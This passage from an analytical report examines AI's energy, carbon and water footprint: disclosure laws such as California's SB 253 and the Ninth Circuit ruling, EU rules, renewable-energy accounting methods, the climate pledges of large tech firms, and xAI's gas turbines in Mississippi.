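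OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, comes closer to what a reader would need. It gives the computing time used for training, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but not the energy, although Aczel and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing it. At 700 watts per chip, the chips alone would use about 1.5 gigawatt-hours. Multiplying by 1.74 for the rest of the servers, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* does, and by a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to about 3 gigawatt-hours. This is a fair estimate of electricity use from a single published number, but readers can't work out the carbon or water footprint without also knowing where the training took place.

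*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) found that developers had become less transparent about environmental costs as their models grew. Luccioni's firm, Sustainable AI Group, now assesses the climate impact of leading AI models. She told Raimonde and Maxwell that it has to start with estimates and stand-ins, and they report that it uses open-source models in place of many closed ones. She said that businesses that use AI have no idea of its impact, and that many people who want to make sustainable choices about it are "flying blind".

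## Laws that require companies to disclose

Guterres's call is not legally binding, but governments already require some of the disclosure he asked for. The most important law for OpenAI and Anthropic is a California climate law, the first to require them to report greenhouse gas emissions. European Union law also requires reporting on energy and water, but officials publish little of what they collect. US federal regulators have largely abandoned the issue.

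### California's SB 253

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, in October 2023. It requires reports from listed and private companies that are based in the United States, do business in California and have total annual revenue of more than $1 billion, wherever they earn it. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) describes the threshold as a billion dollars of business in the state, which would exempt many companies that the law covers. Foreign developers such as Mistral do not have to report, though a large enough American subsidiary might.

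Marketplace puts the number of companies at about 2,500. The federal appeals court that reviewed the law estimated 1,971, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

Each company reports its Scope 1 emissions (from the fuel it burns) and Scope 2 emissions (from the energy it buys) for its previous financial year to the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator. Emissions count wherever they occur, as Raimonde and Maxwell note, so a company must include a data centre in Virginia as well as one in Los Angeles. From 2027 companies were also supposed to report Scope 3, the emissions from the rest of their supply chain and products. The law does not require companies to report their use of electricity, water or land.

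The law set the first deadline for 30 June 2026, and the board announced a delay to 10 August, as Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) reported. The board then withdrew its draft regulation in late June and revised it. The final version took effect on 12 October and moved the deadline to 10 November, less than a month later.

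The board relaxed the reporting requirements for the first year. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) explains that a company that already had emissions data on 5 December 2024, or was collecting it, could submit an existing report or fill in the board's template. A company that had no data and was not collecting any by that date could send a letter saying so. An AI developer that had grown quickly might have qualified to send the letter. Anthropic was still working to measure its company-wide footprint in August 2026, although it may have held some of the data earlier.

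The penalties are small for companies of this size. The statute caps them at $500,000 for a reporting year, which is 0.05 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company it covers. In December 2024 the board said it would not punish incomplete first reports from companies that acted in good faith. Supporters of the law are counting on publicity instead. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the board, told Marketplace she hoped that publishing the figures would put pressure on companies to clean up.

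### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 9 November 2026, the day before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, partly blocked the law. The US Chamber of Commerce, a national farmers' organisation and California business associations had sued, Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. They also challenged a companion law, SB 261, which would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

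The business groups argued that both laws violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution by forcing companies to speak. The three judges decided only which of the groups' claims were likely to succeed, and therefore which parts of the laws California could enforce while the case continues.

Their answer depended on the kind of speech each requirement compels. American courts give governments more room to regulate commercial speech, such as factual statements connected with a sale or an investment, than other speech. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which meant the state had to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest. They applied strict scrutiny to other speech, a test few laws survive because the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

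The Ninth Circuit allowed SB 253's Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements to proceed. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote the majority opinion, reasoned that companies would be stating facts about their own operations that bear on investment decisions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets". She accepted that California has a substantial interest in informing investors and cutting emissions, and credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 per cent where such reporting was compulsory.

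She found the state's third argument, that reporting would prevent misleading green advertising, less persuasive because California had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. But she also rejected the business groups' claim that the state should have limited the law to listed companies or estimated the emissions itself. If the law had covered only listed companies, Anthropic would not have had to file anything on 10 November, because it did not go public until 19 November.

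The Scope 3 requirement failed in court because it covers what other companies do. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court called this "diffuse third-party conduct" and applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers and customers or estimate it from industry averages, and the judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement. In their view, California could have encouraged voluntary reports or published its own estimates instead. They also found the connection between Scope 3 emissions and an investor's risk too remote, and the state had submitted no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

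SB 261 failed the same test. To describe its climate risks, a company has to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. The judges regarded these statements as opinions on a politically contested subject, unlike a count of the previous year's emissions.

The ruling is preliminary, so Marketplace went too far in reporting that the court had found the Scope 3 reports illegal. The court sent the case back to a district judge to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the judge could block the whole law, including the reports that companies have just filed. One of the three appeal judges, Mark Bennett, dissented in part, and WilmerHale thought further review was likely, either by a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or by the Supreme Court. California's legislature could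 also try again with a narrower law in 2027.

### Why Scope 3 matters for AI

Before the ruling, Raimonde and Maxwell pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to delay reporting most of their emissions until 2027 by classifying their rented computing as Scope 3. The ruling made that possible one-year delay indefinite.

A developer that buys computing as a service, without control over the data centre, could normally report little more than its office electricity to California and still comply fully. Whether a particular developer can do so depends on its contracts and the accounting approach it chooses.

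The data-centre owner may have to report the same emissions. Microsoft and Amazon are large enough to fall under SB 253, so much of the carbon from AI should appear in their reports, though not under the names of the developers who caused it. Some could be missing from California's reports altogether, because tenant and owner can both classify a rented building's electricity as Scope 3.

The court's reasoning makes sense for a supermarket with thousands of suppliers, but it fits AI developers badly because they rent their computing from a few operators that meter the electricity. The connection with investors is not remote either, since Anthropic, in its own listing documents, warns them about the price and supply of power.

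The judges' concern about accuracy is stronger. In the example from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the estimate based on a customer's bill was three to four times as high as the one based on the provider's data. But this discrepancy is a reason to make providers hand over the data. A law that covered only purchased computing and required operators to supply the figures might have a better chance in court than one that covers everything a company buys and sells.

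### What AI companies filed in November

OpenAI filed reports on its Scope 1 and 2 emissions with California, according to Bot Mutiny's *ClientEarth and Leitmotiv File UN Complaint Over OpenAI Emissions, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* article. OpenAI spokesman Aaron McLear declined to share them. No figures from filings by OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX appear to have become public by early December 2026. When Worland wrote about Anthropic's share sale on 20 November, ten days after the deadline, the company was still saying little about the climate effects of its growth.

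OpenAI probably can't keep its emissions figures private for long, because SB 253 requires companies to disclose them publicly. When the reports come out, the note explaining which data centres the total includes will matter more than the total itself. A very small total would suggest that the company had left out its rented computing.

The *WIRED* article covered a complaint by two campaign groups, ClientEarth and Leitmotiv, to United Nations human rights experts on 2 December. The groups faulted OpenAI for not documenting its emissions publicly and estimated them at more than 127 million tons of CO2 equivalent by 2030. UN University projects 158 million tonnes in 2030 for all AI worldwide. The complaint also counts construction and chips, which UN University leaves out, but such a large share for one company still seems implausible. Leitmotiv's co-founder Max Schulze, however, thinks the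 estimate may be too low because it leaves out gas plants built on site. OpenAI could settle some of this by publishing what it has already sent to California.

### European rules on buildings, models and companies

The European Union has three relevant laws, each with a different aim. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires every EU data centre with a capacity of at least 500 kilowatts to report to a central database, according to *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026). That threshold is low, at one two-hundredth of the 100-megawatt example. Operators report the building's electricity use, water intake and floor area, among other things, but not its carbon emissions. Officials could estimate the emissions from the electricity use and the local grid, but residents could not because the EU publishes only aggregate figures.

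The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to the models themselves. A company that offers a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has to document the computing and energy used to train it. Developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job, have to document the computing but not the energy. The Act does not mention the energy used for inference.

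A 2025 code of practice, which most major AI companies have signed, adds the amount of computing used for inference. Signing is voluntary, and a company can withdraw and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Ebert and colleagues also doubt the legal basis for the addition, because the drafters relied on a part of the Act that concerns a model's development rather than its use. The documents go to authorities that must keep them confidential, so researchers and the public don't see them.

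Two estimates suggest that even a published figure for the energy used in a final training run would cover only a small part of the total. Ebert and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024, in which final training runs took 5.7 per cent and research and development 64.5 per cent. That leaves about 30 per cent for everything else, including answering users. UN University attributes 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy use to inference. The two estimates can both be right, since the first covers one company's spending and the second covers energy use across all AI, but they differ so much that any general statement about training and inference is doubtful.

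The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 applies to whole companies and comes closest to what Guterres wanted. It covers all three scopes of emissions, and its reporting standards include water and ecosystems if a company judges them material to its business. Raimonde and Maxwell expected it to require OpenAI and Anthropic to report all their emissions by 2029. That date is uncertain because the EU has already postponed the directive, and Raimonde and Maxwell warned of further delays. In December 2025, after the Trump administration had pressed for changes, the European Parliament also agreed to an amendment that greatly reduced the directive's scope.

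Marketplace attributes the carbon reports that Google and Microsoft publish to the EU's requirements. Both companies published such figures before the EU directive existed, so it can't be why they started, although it may discourage them from stopping.

### The retreat of the US securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024. Larger listed companies would have had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions if these were material to investors. The commission had dropped Scope 3 from an earlier draft. It paused the rules in April 2024 because of lawsuits, and in March 2025, under the second Trump administration, it stopped defending them in court. It has since moved to scrap them, over objections from groups including the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ebert and colleagues write that the SEC halted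 enforcement, but companies never had to report under the rules.

The loss matters for Anthropic, which is now a listed company and would probably have had to comply with the rules eventually. It matters less for Guterres's other requests, because the rules did not require companies to report water consumption or land use.

Congress has not filled the gap, and Ebert and colleagues describe the environmental bills introduced there in recent years as largely symbolic. President Trump has issued an executive order meant to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. SB 253 is a climate law that covers all large companies, so the order seems to threaten it less than the Ninth Circuit case does. California also has a disclosure law specifically for AI developers, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. It requires them to publish summaries of their training data, but not to disclose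 their energy or computing use.

### Buildings rather than models

Ebert and colleagues compared the law in eleven jurisdictions in March 2026 and found that governments that regulate the energy used for AI usually do so at the data centre, through energy-efficiency or carbon-pricing laws written for the whole economy. Only the EU had binding rules on disclosing the energy used by an AI model. None of the eleven jurisdictions required companies to tell the public how much energy their models use for inference or where the computing takes place.

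Japan's building rules are among the stricter ones. Companies whose energy use exceeds a threshold must report it and their plans to improve, and data centres have a target power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4 by 2030. Companies that fail to comply can be fined. The target is not very demanding, as Amazon already reports a PUE of 1.14 for its data centres. China sets mandatory efficiency standards and steers new data centres towards its western regions, where energy is more plentiful, but does not require operators to publish anything. Britain and Canada mostly leave the matter to companies, and India has not settled on a policy.

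Regulators who collect data only on whole data centres can't tell what the computers are used for. Suppose two data centres each use 1,051 gigawatt-hours a year, one for short chat answers and the other for reasoning models. At Bahi's central estimates, the first could produce about 3.1 trillion answers and the second about 224 billion, yet both could report the same electricity use, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water use. Ebert and colleagues report tests in which reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning, and some used 150 to 700 times as much as the model they were built on.

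Ebert and colleagues want governments to require companies to publish an annual total of energy, carbon and water for each AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies would also publish the number of requests, how much energy use varies between requests and the share of answers that came from a stored copy, so that outsiders could check whether the total was plausible. Ebert and colleagues also propose compulsory energy ratings based on the AI Energy Score. Two of them, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni, have worked on that project, so they are not neutral about which rating to choose.

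They argue that none of this would reveal trade secrets, because too many unknown factors affect energy use for a rival to infer a company's hardware and software. That is convincing about hardware and software, but a rival would learn a good deal from the number of requests alone, since it shows how fast a product is growing. They don't really answer that objection. A requirement to disclose the annual totals would be easier to pass, because they give away less.

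Developers can also avoid rules that apply to individual data centres by serving European users from a country that requires no reporting, and Ebert and colleagues warn that differences between national laws may encourage this. Company-wide rules, such as SB 253 and the EU's corporate directive, are harder to avoid by moving servers. Some other countries have adopted reporting rules based on the International Sustainability Standards Board's global standards, but several have kept these rules voluntary.

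### Carbon, water and land

The table shows what the main laws require on carbon, water, land and electricity.

| Law | Carbon | Water | Land | Electricity | Who sees the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 253 | Scopes 1 and 2; Scope 3 blocked | No | No | No | The public |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | No | Water entering the site | Floor area | Yes, for each building | Officials; the public sees aggregates |
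| EU AI Act | No | No | No | Training only | Officials |
| EU corporate sustainability directive | All scopes, for AI developers by 2029 | If material | If material | If material | The public |
| SEC climate rules (never applied) | Scopes 1 and 2, if material | No | No | No | Nobody |

Disclosure laws cover carbon best, but for developers that rent their computing, the emissions that California can force them to disclose may be the smallest part of their carbon footprint. The EU's building rules count the water that enters a data centre, but not the water that power stations consume to supply its electricity. Power stations account for by far the larger share of Meta's water use.

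The only land figure that any of these laws reliably produces is the floor area of European data centres, which excludes the land used by power plants, reservoirs and mines. None of the five laws provides local figures for people who live near an American data centre. Residents of Phoenix can look up how much water Microsoft's data centres there withdraw only because Microsoft chose to publish it.

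## How a company can claim to run on renewable electricity

A data centre on an ordinary grid runs on whatever mix of power stations is supplying that grid at the time, no matter what its owner has bought. Nobody can trace electricity from a particular wind farm to a particular server. When a company calls such a data centre renewable, it means it has bought the right to claim as much renewable generation as the data centre used. Whether a company has met Guterres's request to use renewable power therefore depends largely on the rules for these claims.

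### Certificates, purchase agreements and on-site panels

A renewable energy certificate records that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The plant's owner can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately, as an "unbundled" certificate. A wind farm could sell its power to a local utility and its certificates to a data-centre owner several states away. The buyer then retires the certificates so that nobody else can use them. The utility's customers still receive the wind power, but only the data-centre owner may claim to use it.

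A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract for the output of a particular plant, which a company often signs before construction starts. Many of these contracts are purely financial. Suppose a company guarantees a solar developer $40 per megawatt-hour. If the market price is $30, the company pays the developer the $10 difference, and if the price is $50, the developer pays the company $10. The developer earns $40 either way, and the company normally receives the certificates. The company's data centre still buys its electricity from the local utility.

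A company can also put solar panels or wind turbines beside the data centre. This is closest to what most people imagine when they hear "renewable-powered", but a solar farm big enough for a 100-megawatt data centre would cover several square kilometres. If the company sells the certificates from its panels, it gives up the right to call that electricity renewable.

Amazon has counted the renewable part of its grid supply as well as the output of its own projects. Under the 2022 edition of its *Renewable Energy Methodology*, the company adds the two and divides the sum by its energy use. On a grid that is 40 per cent renewable, a data centre that uses 2,400 megawatt-hours would get credit for 960 without contracting for any renewable power, and contracts for the other 1,440 would bring it to 100 per cent. One argument for this method is that customers pay for the grid's wind farms through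 their bills, but another company may hold the certificates for the same power.

### Location-based and market-based emissions

Since 2015, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol has required companies with electricity contracts to report Scope 2 emissions in two ways, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based method uses the local grid's average emissions, while the market-based method uses the emissions from the electricity a company has chosen to buy. Under the market-based method, a megawatt-hour with a wind certificate counts as zero emissions.

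By Le Goff's figures, Microsoft's 2024 emissions were 97 per cent lower under the market-based method than under the location-based method, and Google's were 73 per cent lower. Le Goff considers the location-based totals more accurate because they are based on the grids where the companies use electricity. These totals are a better guide to where the power came from, but they barely reflect the benefit of a useful contract. If two companies run identical data centres on the same grid and only one pays for a new wind farm, both data centres will have the same location-based emissions.

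The market-based method has a different flaw, which is that it can undercount the emissions of customers who don't buy certificates. Suppose a grid supplies 400 megawatt-hours from wind and 600 from gas, and the gas plants emit 240 tonnes of CO2. One company uses 400 megawatt-hours, buys all the wind certificates and reports zero emissions. The other customers, who use the remaining 600 megawatt-hours, should then report all 240 tonnes, because only gas power is left for them to claim. Accountants call this unclaimed power the residual mix. Where no emissions figure for the residual mix exists, the present rules let those customers use the grid average of 0.24 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so they report 144 tonnes and no customer's market-based total includes the other 96.

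A company can claim 100 per cent renewable electricity and still report market-based emissions. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* says that the company matched all its electricity with renewable energy in the year to June 2025, yet its market-based Scope 2 emissions were 2.7 million tonnes, 22 per cent of the location-based figure. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft adds up its purchases worldwide for the matching claim, while Scope 2 rules don't let a surplus in one market cancel a shortfall in another.

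### One day at a 100-megawatt data centre

A data centre might use 100 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour, or 2,400 a day. Its owner might have a contract with a solar farm that generates 300 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day, which is also 2,400. Because the daily totals match, the owner can call the data centre 100 per cent renewable and report no market-based emissions.

Hourly matching gives credit only for renewable power generated in the same hour as the data centre uses it:

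hourly share = sum over all hours of the smaller of (electricity used, renewable electricity bought) ÷ total electricity used

The data centre can claim 100 of the 300 megawatt-hours in each of the eight sunny hours and none in the other 16. The hourly share is 800 ÷ 2,400, or 33 per cent, and the remaining 1,600 megawatt-hours come from the grid. At the world average of 422 grams per kilowatt-hour, generating them emits about 675 tonnes.

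| Method | Renewable share | Emissions for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based, matched over the whole day | 100% | 0 |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 33% | 675 tonnes |
| Location-based | Not used | 1,013 tonnes |

Companies usually match over a year, which is looser still, since sunshine in June can then cover a night in December.

The owner's zero can be a fair description of the net effect on emissions. The solar farm sends 1,600 surplus megawatt-hours to other customers during the day, and gas or coal plants may burn less fuel as a result. If the surplus displaces power as dirty as the power the data centre uses at night, the emissions avoided during the day cancel out those caused at night. If the grid already has more solar power at midday than it can use, the surplus displaces very little, but annual matching still gives the owner a zero.

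Hourly matching also changes what a company has reason to buy. A second solar farm of the same size would raise the daily figure to 200 per cent but leave the hourly figure at 33 per cent. If the owner instead replaced half of the original solar contract with wind power that supplied a steady 50 megawatt-hours every hour, the daily total would still be 2,400 megawatt-hours, but the hourly share would double to 67 per cent.

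### Whether a purchase builds new plants

Buying an unbundled certificate from an old wind farm is unlikely to lead to new generation, because the farm already exists and would run without the sale. Even for a new project, certificates that add $2 to a megawatt-hour worth $40 will rarely be enough to secure a bank loan. A purchase agreement signed before construction is more likely to secure one, because it fixes the plant's income for many years.

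Microsoft in effect accepted this criticism when it paused its use of such certificates, which accounts for much of the jump in its market-based Scope 2 emissions. Its sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, said in Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) that the decision increases reported emissions in the near term but "actually helps expand carbon-free electricity capacity". Whether it expands capacity depends on what Microsoft does with the money it no longer spends on certificates. The increase in reported emissions is good evidence that much of what the certificates had subtracted from the company's accounts was still being emitted.

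Long-term contracts are more likely to lead to new power plants, but the capacity companies announce is often not running yet. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, says Google signed new clean energy agreements for over 12 gigawatts in 2025 and describes what they will supply "once operational". About half of Microsoft's contracted carbon-free capacity is still in planning, according to S&P Global. Some of these plants might also have been built for another buyer, so a signed contract doesn't prove that the company caused the plant to be built.

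The evidence for hourly matching is weaker than its supporters suggest. Zero Carbon Analytics, a research group, argues that annual matching is too inaccurate to give companies the right incentives. The wind and solar example supports this, since only hourly matching rewards companies for buying power generated at night. But a company could also reach a high hourly score by buying certificates from a fifty-year-old dam, which would add no new renewable capacity. For this reason, some respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation wanted to limit claims to newer projects. Others feared that the cost of hourly matching would drive buyers out of the market. The consultation did not test either group's predictions about how companies would behave.

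### What the four large operators promise

| Company | Promise | Deadline | Matching | Does nuclear count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Carbon-free electricity for all operations | 2030 | Every hour, on the local grid | Yes |
| Microsoft | Renewable purchases equal to electricity use | Met for the year to June 2025 | Annual total | No |
| Microsoft | Clean purchases equal to use in every hour | 2030, under review | Every hour | Unclear |
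| Amazon | Renewable purchases equal to electricity use | 2025, met since 2023 | Annual total | No |
| Amazon | 65 per cent lower emissions per megawatt-hour than in 2019 | 2030 | None; an average intensity | Yes |
| Meta | Net-zero emissions, including suppliers | 2030, under review | None; an emissions total | Yes, because it lowers emissions |

Google has kept its goal of using carbon-free energy around the clock by 2030, which ESG Dive still listed among the company's targets after its 2026 report. Google wrote in that report that "reaching our climate moonshot is getting harder", according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. The word "moonshot" does not signal a retreat from the 2030 energy goal, because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used it when he announced the goal in 2020. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's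 climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) treats the word as a sign of retreat, a complaint that fits Google's separate net-zero target better. The Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly that Google had moved that target to an appendix in 2025 and renamed it a moonshot. Google's power contracts, which Trellis puts at more than 35 gigawatts, include nuclear plants as well as wind, solar and geothermal.

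Microsoft may weaken its promise. Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported on 6 May that the company was considering delaying or abandoning its 2030 target of matching all its electricity use by the hour. A spokesperson said Microsoft was looking for ways to keep its annual matching goal and did not comment on the hourly one, according to EnergyNow (2026). The company does not appear to have announced a decision since. Its July report repeats the annual claim but includes no hourly target in its list of the 2020 commitments that still guide the company.

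Specialists already disagreed about the annual claim when Microsoft first made it in February. In *Microsoft says it hit a key climate milestone*, Kim found that some experts saw meaningful progress and others thought matching was the wrong approach. Both views are reasonable, because Microsoft has bought a great deal of renewable power but the claim doesn't describe what its servers run on. Microsoft also wants to add "all forms of carbon-free electricity" to its grids, and has a contract to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that closed in 2019 for economic reasons.

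Amazon's position is harder to judge because the company has changed its measure. In its *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025), it promised to match all its electricity with renewable energy by 2025, five years earlier than first planned, and it says it has done so every year since 2023. On 17 November 2026 it set a new goal of cutting the emissions from each megawatt-hour it uses by 65 per cent between 2019 and 2030 (Hurst, 2026, *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*).

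Amazon's new goal allows its total emissions to rise above their 2019 level if its electricity use grows to more than about 2.9 times the 2019 level (1 ÷ 0.35). Google's electricity use has already reached 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Trellis. If Amazon's grew by the same amount, it could hit its target and still emit over a fifth more than in 2019. Outsiders can't tell how close Amazon is to that point because it doesn't publish its electricity use or, according to *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026), its 2019 baseline. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, which assesses corporate climate plans, told Clancy that the target continues a pattern of "very weak pledges for future action".

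Hurst defends the target by saying that intensity shows whether the electricity supply is getting cleaner "however much we grow". That is true, so the figure is a useful addition to an emissions total, but replacing a renewable energy pledge with it weakens the commitment. The target does not specify a renewable share, and Amazon's portfolio now includes 8.2 gigawatts of planned nuclear power, according to S&P Global (2026).

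Meta's 2030 goal covers its whole supply chain, not just its electricity. Harder and Clancy both reported in November that the company was reconsidering the goal. Meta's contracts appear to cover nearly all its electricity by the annual method, since they brought its market-based Scope 2 emissions close to zero in 2024.

### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's present rules, companies should match certificates "as close as possible" in time to their electricity use, which in practice allows annual totals. In October 2025 the Protocol proposed hourly matching for large companies and a requirement that clean power come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the place of use. Companies would count electricity not covered by certificates at the emission rate of the residual mix or, where none exists, of fossil power, which would include the 96 tonnes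 missing from the earlier example. Smaller companies would be exempt, and a legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts.

Amazon, Apple and other companies asked for the hourly and delivery requirements to be optional, arguing that strict rules would steer money away from the projects that do the most good. Amazon Science's *How we count carbon emissions from electricity matters* objects that the current method gives a megawatt-hour of renewable power the same value whichever grid it joins. In India, where coal supplies more than 70 per cent of electricity, Amazon supports 14 large wind and solar projects. If the 2,400 megawatt-hours of solar power in the example displaced Indian coal power that emits 900 kilograms per megawatt-hour, they would avoid 2,160 tonnes of emissions, about twice the data centre's location-based total.

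This is a good argument for building solar farms in India, but not for saying that a data centre in Virginia runs on them. The GHG Protocol responds that Scope 2 is an inventory of the energy a company both buys and uses, and that effects elsewhere should be reported separately. A company could publish the 2,160 tonnes beside its Scope 2 figure without subtracting them from it.

Google is on the other side in practice, since its 2030 goal is based on hourly and local matching. Open MIC, a group that campaigns through shareholders, gave Google credit for moving away from certificates and criticised Amazon and Meta for relying on them. Companies on both sides have an interest in the outcome, because the proposed rules would make a company that has spent years matching its power purchases to its hourly use look good, and would add millions of tonnes to the reported emissions of one that has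 bought solar power wherever it was cheapest.

The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 per cent of respondents, while campaign groups and academics made up 13 per cent, so the result mostly reflects the views of those who would have to comply. Campaign groups and academics were split on hourly matching, but more of them supported the delivery rule than opposed it.

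In July the Protocol's standards board asked its technical experts to work on several market-based approaches instead of one. Large companies may therefore be able to choose a method or have to report several figures. Argus Media expected a second consultation later in 2026 and a final standard in 2027 (*GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms*, 2026). The new rules might change little in the companies' accounts before Guterres's deadline, because they would be phased in and would protect old contracts.

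Another standard may expose the gap sooner. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely renewable generation matches their electricity use hour by hour. The initiative is voluntary, and a company does not have to raise a low score. But under this standard, the owner of the example data centre would have to publish its 33 per cent hourly match alongside any claim to use 100 per cent renewable electricity.

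### Which pledges would satisfy Guterres

Guterres's remark to Husain about contracts suggested he meant that each company should buy as much renewable electricity in a year as it uses. Microsoft and Amazon say they already do, and Meta appears to. But on this reading, the word "every" adds nothing to his call. Microsoft is developing at least two data centres that will rely on natural gas, in Texas and West Virginia, according to Axios. It could still report 100 per cent renewable electricity for the year by buying enough wind power elsewhere.

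If Guterres meant that each building should get clean electricity from its own grid, Google's is the only firm pledge of the four that would meet his call, and only if he accepted nuclear power. Microsoft's hourly target might also qualify if the company keeps the target, depending on how strictly it defined a local grid.

None of the four companies has firmly pledged to run every data centre on renewable power alone at every hour. Amazon's new target for 2030 would not by itself satisfy even the loosest reading, because a company can cut its emissions per megawatt-hour by 65 per cent and still buy much of its electricity from gas plants.

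## What powers AI data centres, and what 100% renewable by 2030 would take

The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* estimates that coal generated about 30 per cent of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2024, renewables 27 per cent, gas 26 per cent and nuclear power 15 per cent. These figures describe the physical supply from local grids and on-site generators, regardless of any contracts or certificates the operators hold.

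The table compares the two largest markets with the world. Its last column comes from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the full text of the agency's April 2026 update.

| Share of data centres' electricity | World, 2024 | United States, 2024 | China, 2024 | World, 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 30% | about 15% | nearly 70% | about 20% |
| Renewables | 27% | 24% | nearly 20% | just over a third |
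| Gas | 26% | over 40% | a few per cent | around 30% |
| Nuclear | 15% | about 20% | nearly 10% | about 11% |

American data centres run mainly on gas and Chinese ones mainly on coal. Most Chinese data centres are in the east, where coal dominates the grid, but the government wants new ones built in the west, which has more wind and solar power. In Europe, the IEA expects renewables and nuclear to supply 85 per cent of data centres' electricity by 2030. A company with servers in Europe therefore starts much closer to Guterres's goal than one with servers in Virginia or Shanghai, though some of Europe's low-carbon power is nuclear, which is not renewable.

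### Growth to 2030

In April 2025 the IEA expected renewables to meet nearly half of the growth in data centres' electricity demand to 2030, and gas and coal together to meet more than 40 per cent. In the United States, it expected gas to add over 130 terawatt-hours a year and renewables 110. In China, it expected coal and renewables to each add nearly 90 terawatt-hours a year.

The 2026 update projects that renewables will generate 360 terawatt-hours for data centres in 2030, down from about 410 under the earlier projection, which assumed growth of 22 per cent a year. The agency has barely changed its forecast of total demand. It expects gas generation to more than double, to around 340 terawatt-hours. On these figures, renewables would supply roughly two-fifths of the growth in demand from 2025, rather than half.

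Renewables and nuclear together would then provide a little under half of data centres' electricity in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* forecasts that they will provide half of the world's electricity by then. Technology companies are among the biggest buyers of renewable power, but their servers would still run on an electricity mix no cleaner than the world average.

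### The turbines at Colossus

Some developers burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. The best-known case is Colossus, a pair of data centres that xAI, now part of SpaceX, built in Memphis, Tennessee. The IEA describes a Tennessee project that matches the first of the two. It started in 2024 and 2025 with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines, which served partly as a stopgap. The project cut back on gas when it got a 150-megawatt grid connection, with 150 megawatts of batteries as backup.

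Colossus 2 draws its power from a site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that its turbines needed no air permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than twelve months. A year later there were 69 turbines, 42 of which had arrived between late March and mid-July 2026. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists all 69, and their rated capacities add up to about 1.8 gigawatts.

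The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April under the federal Clean Air Act over at least 27 gas turbines in Mississippi. It said the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and asked for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI argued that it had relied on the regulator's advice. On 19 October the court rejected an attempt by the US Justice Department to end the case. On 30 October a federal judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss it, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state's view did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay anything.

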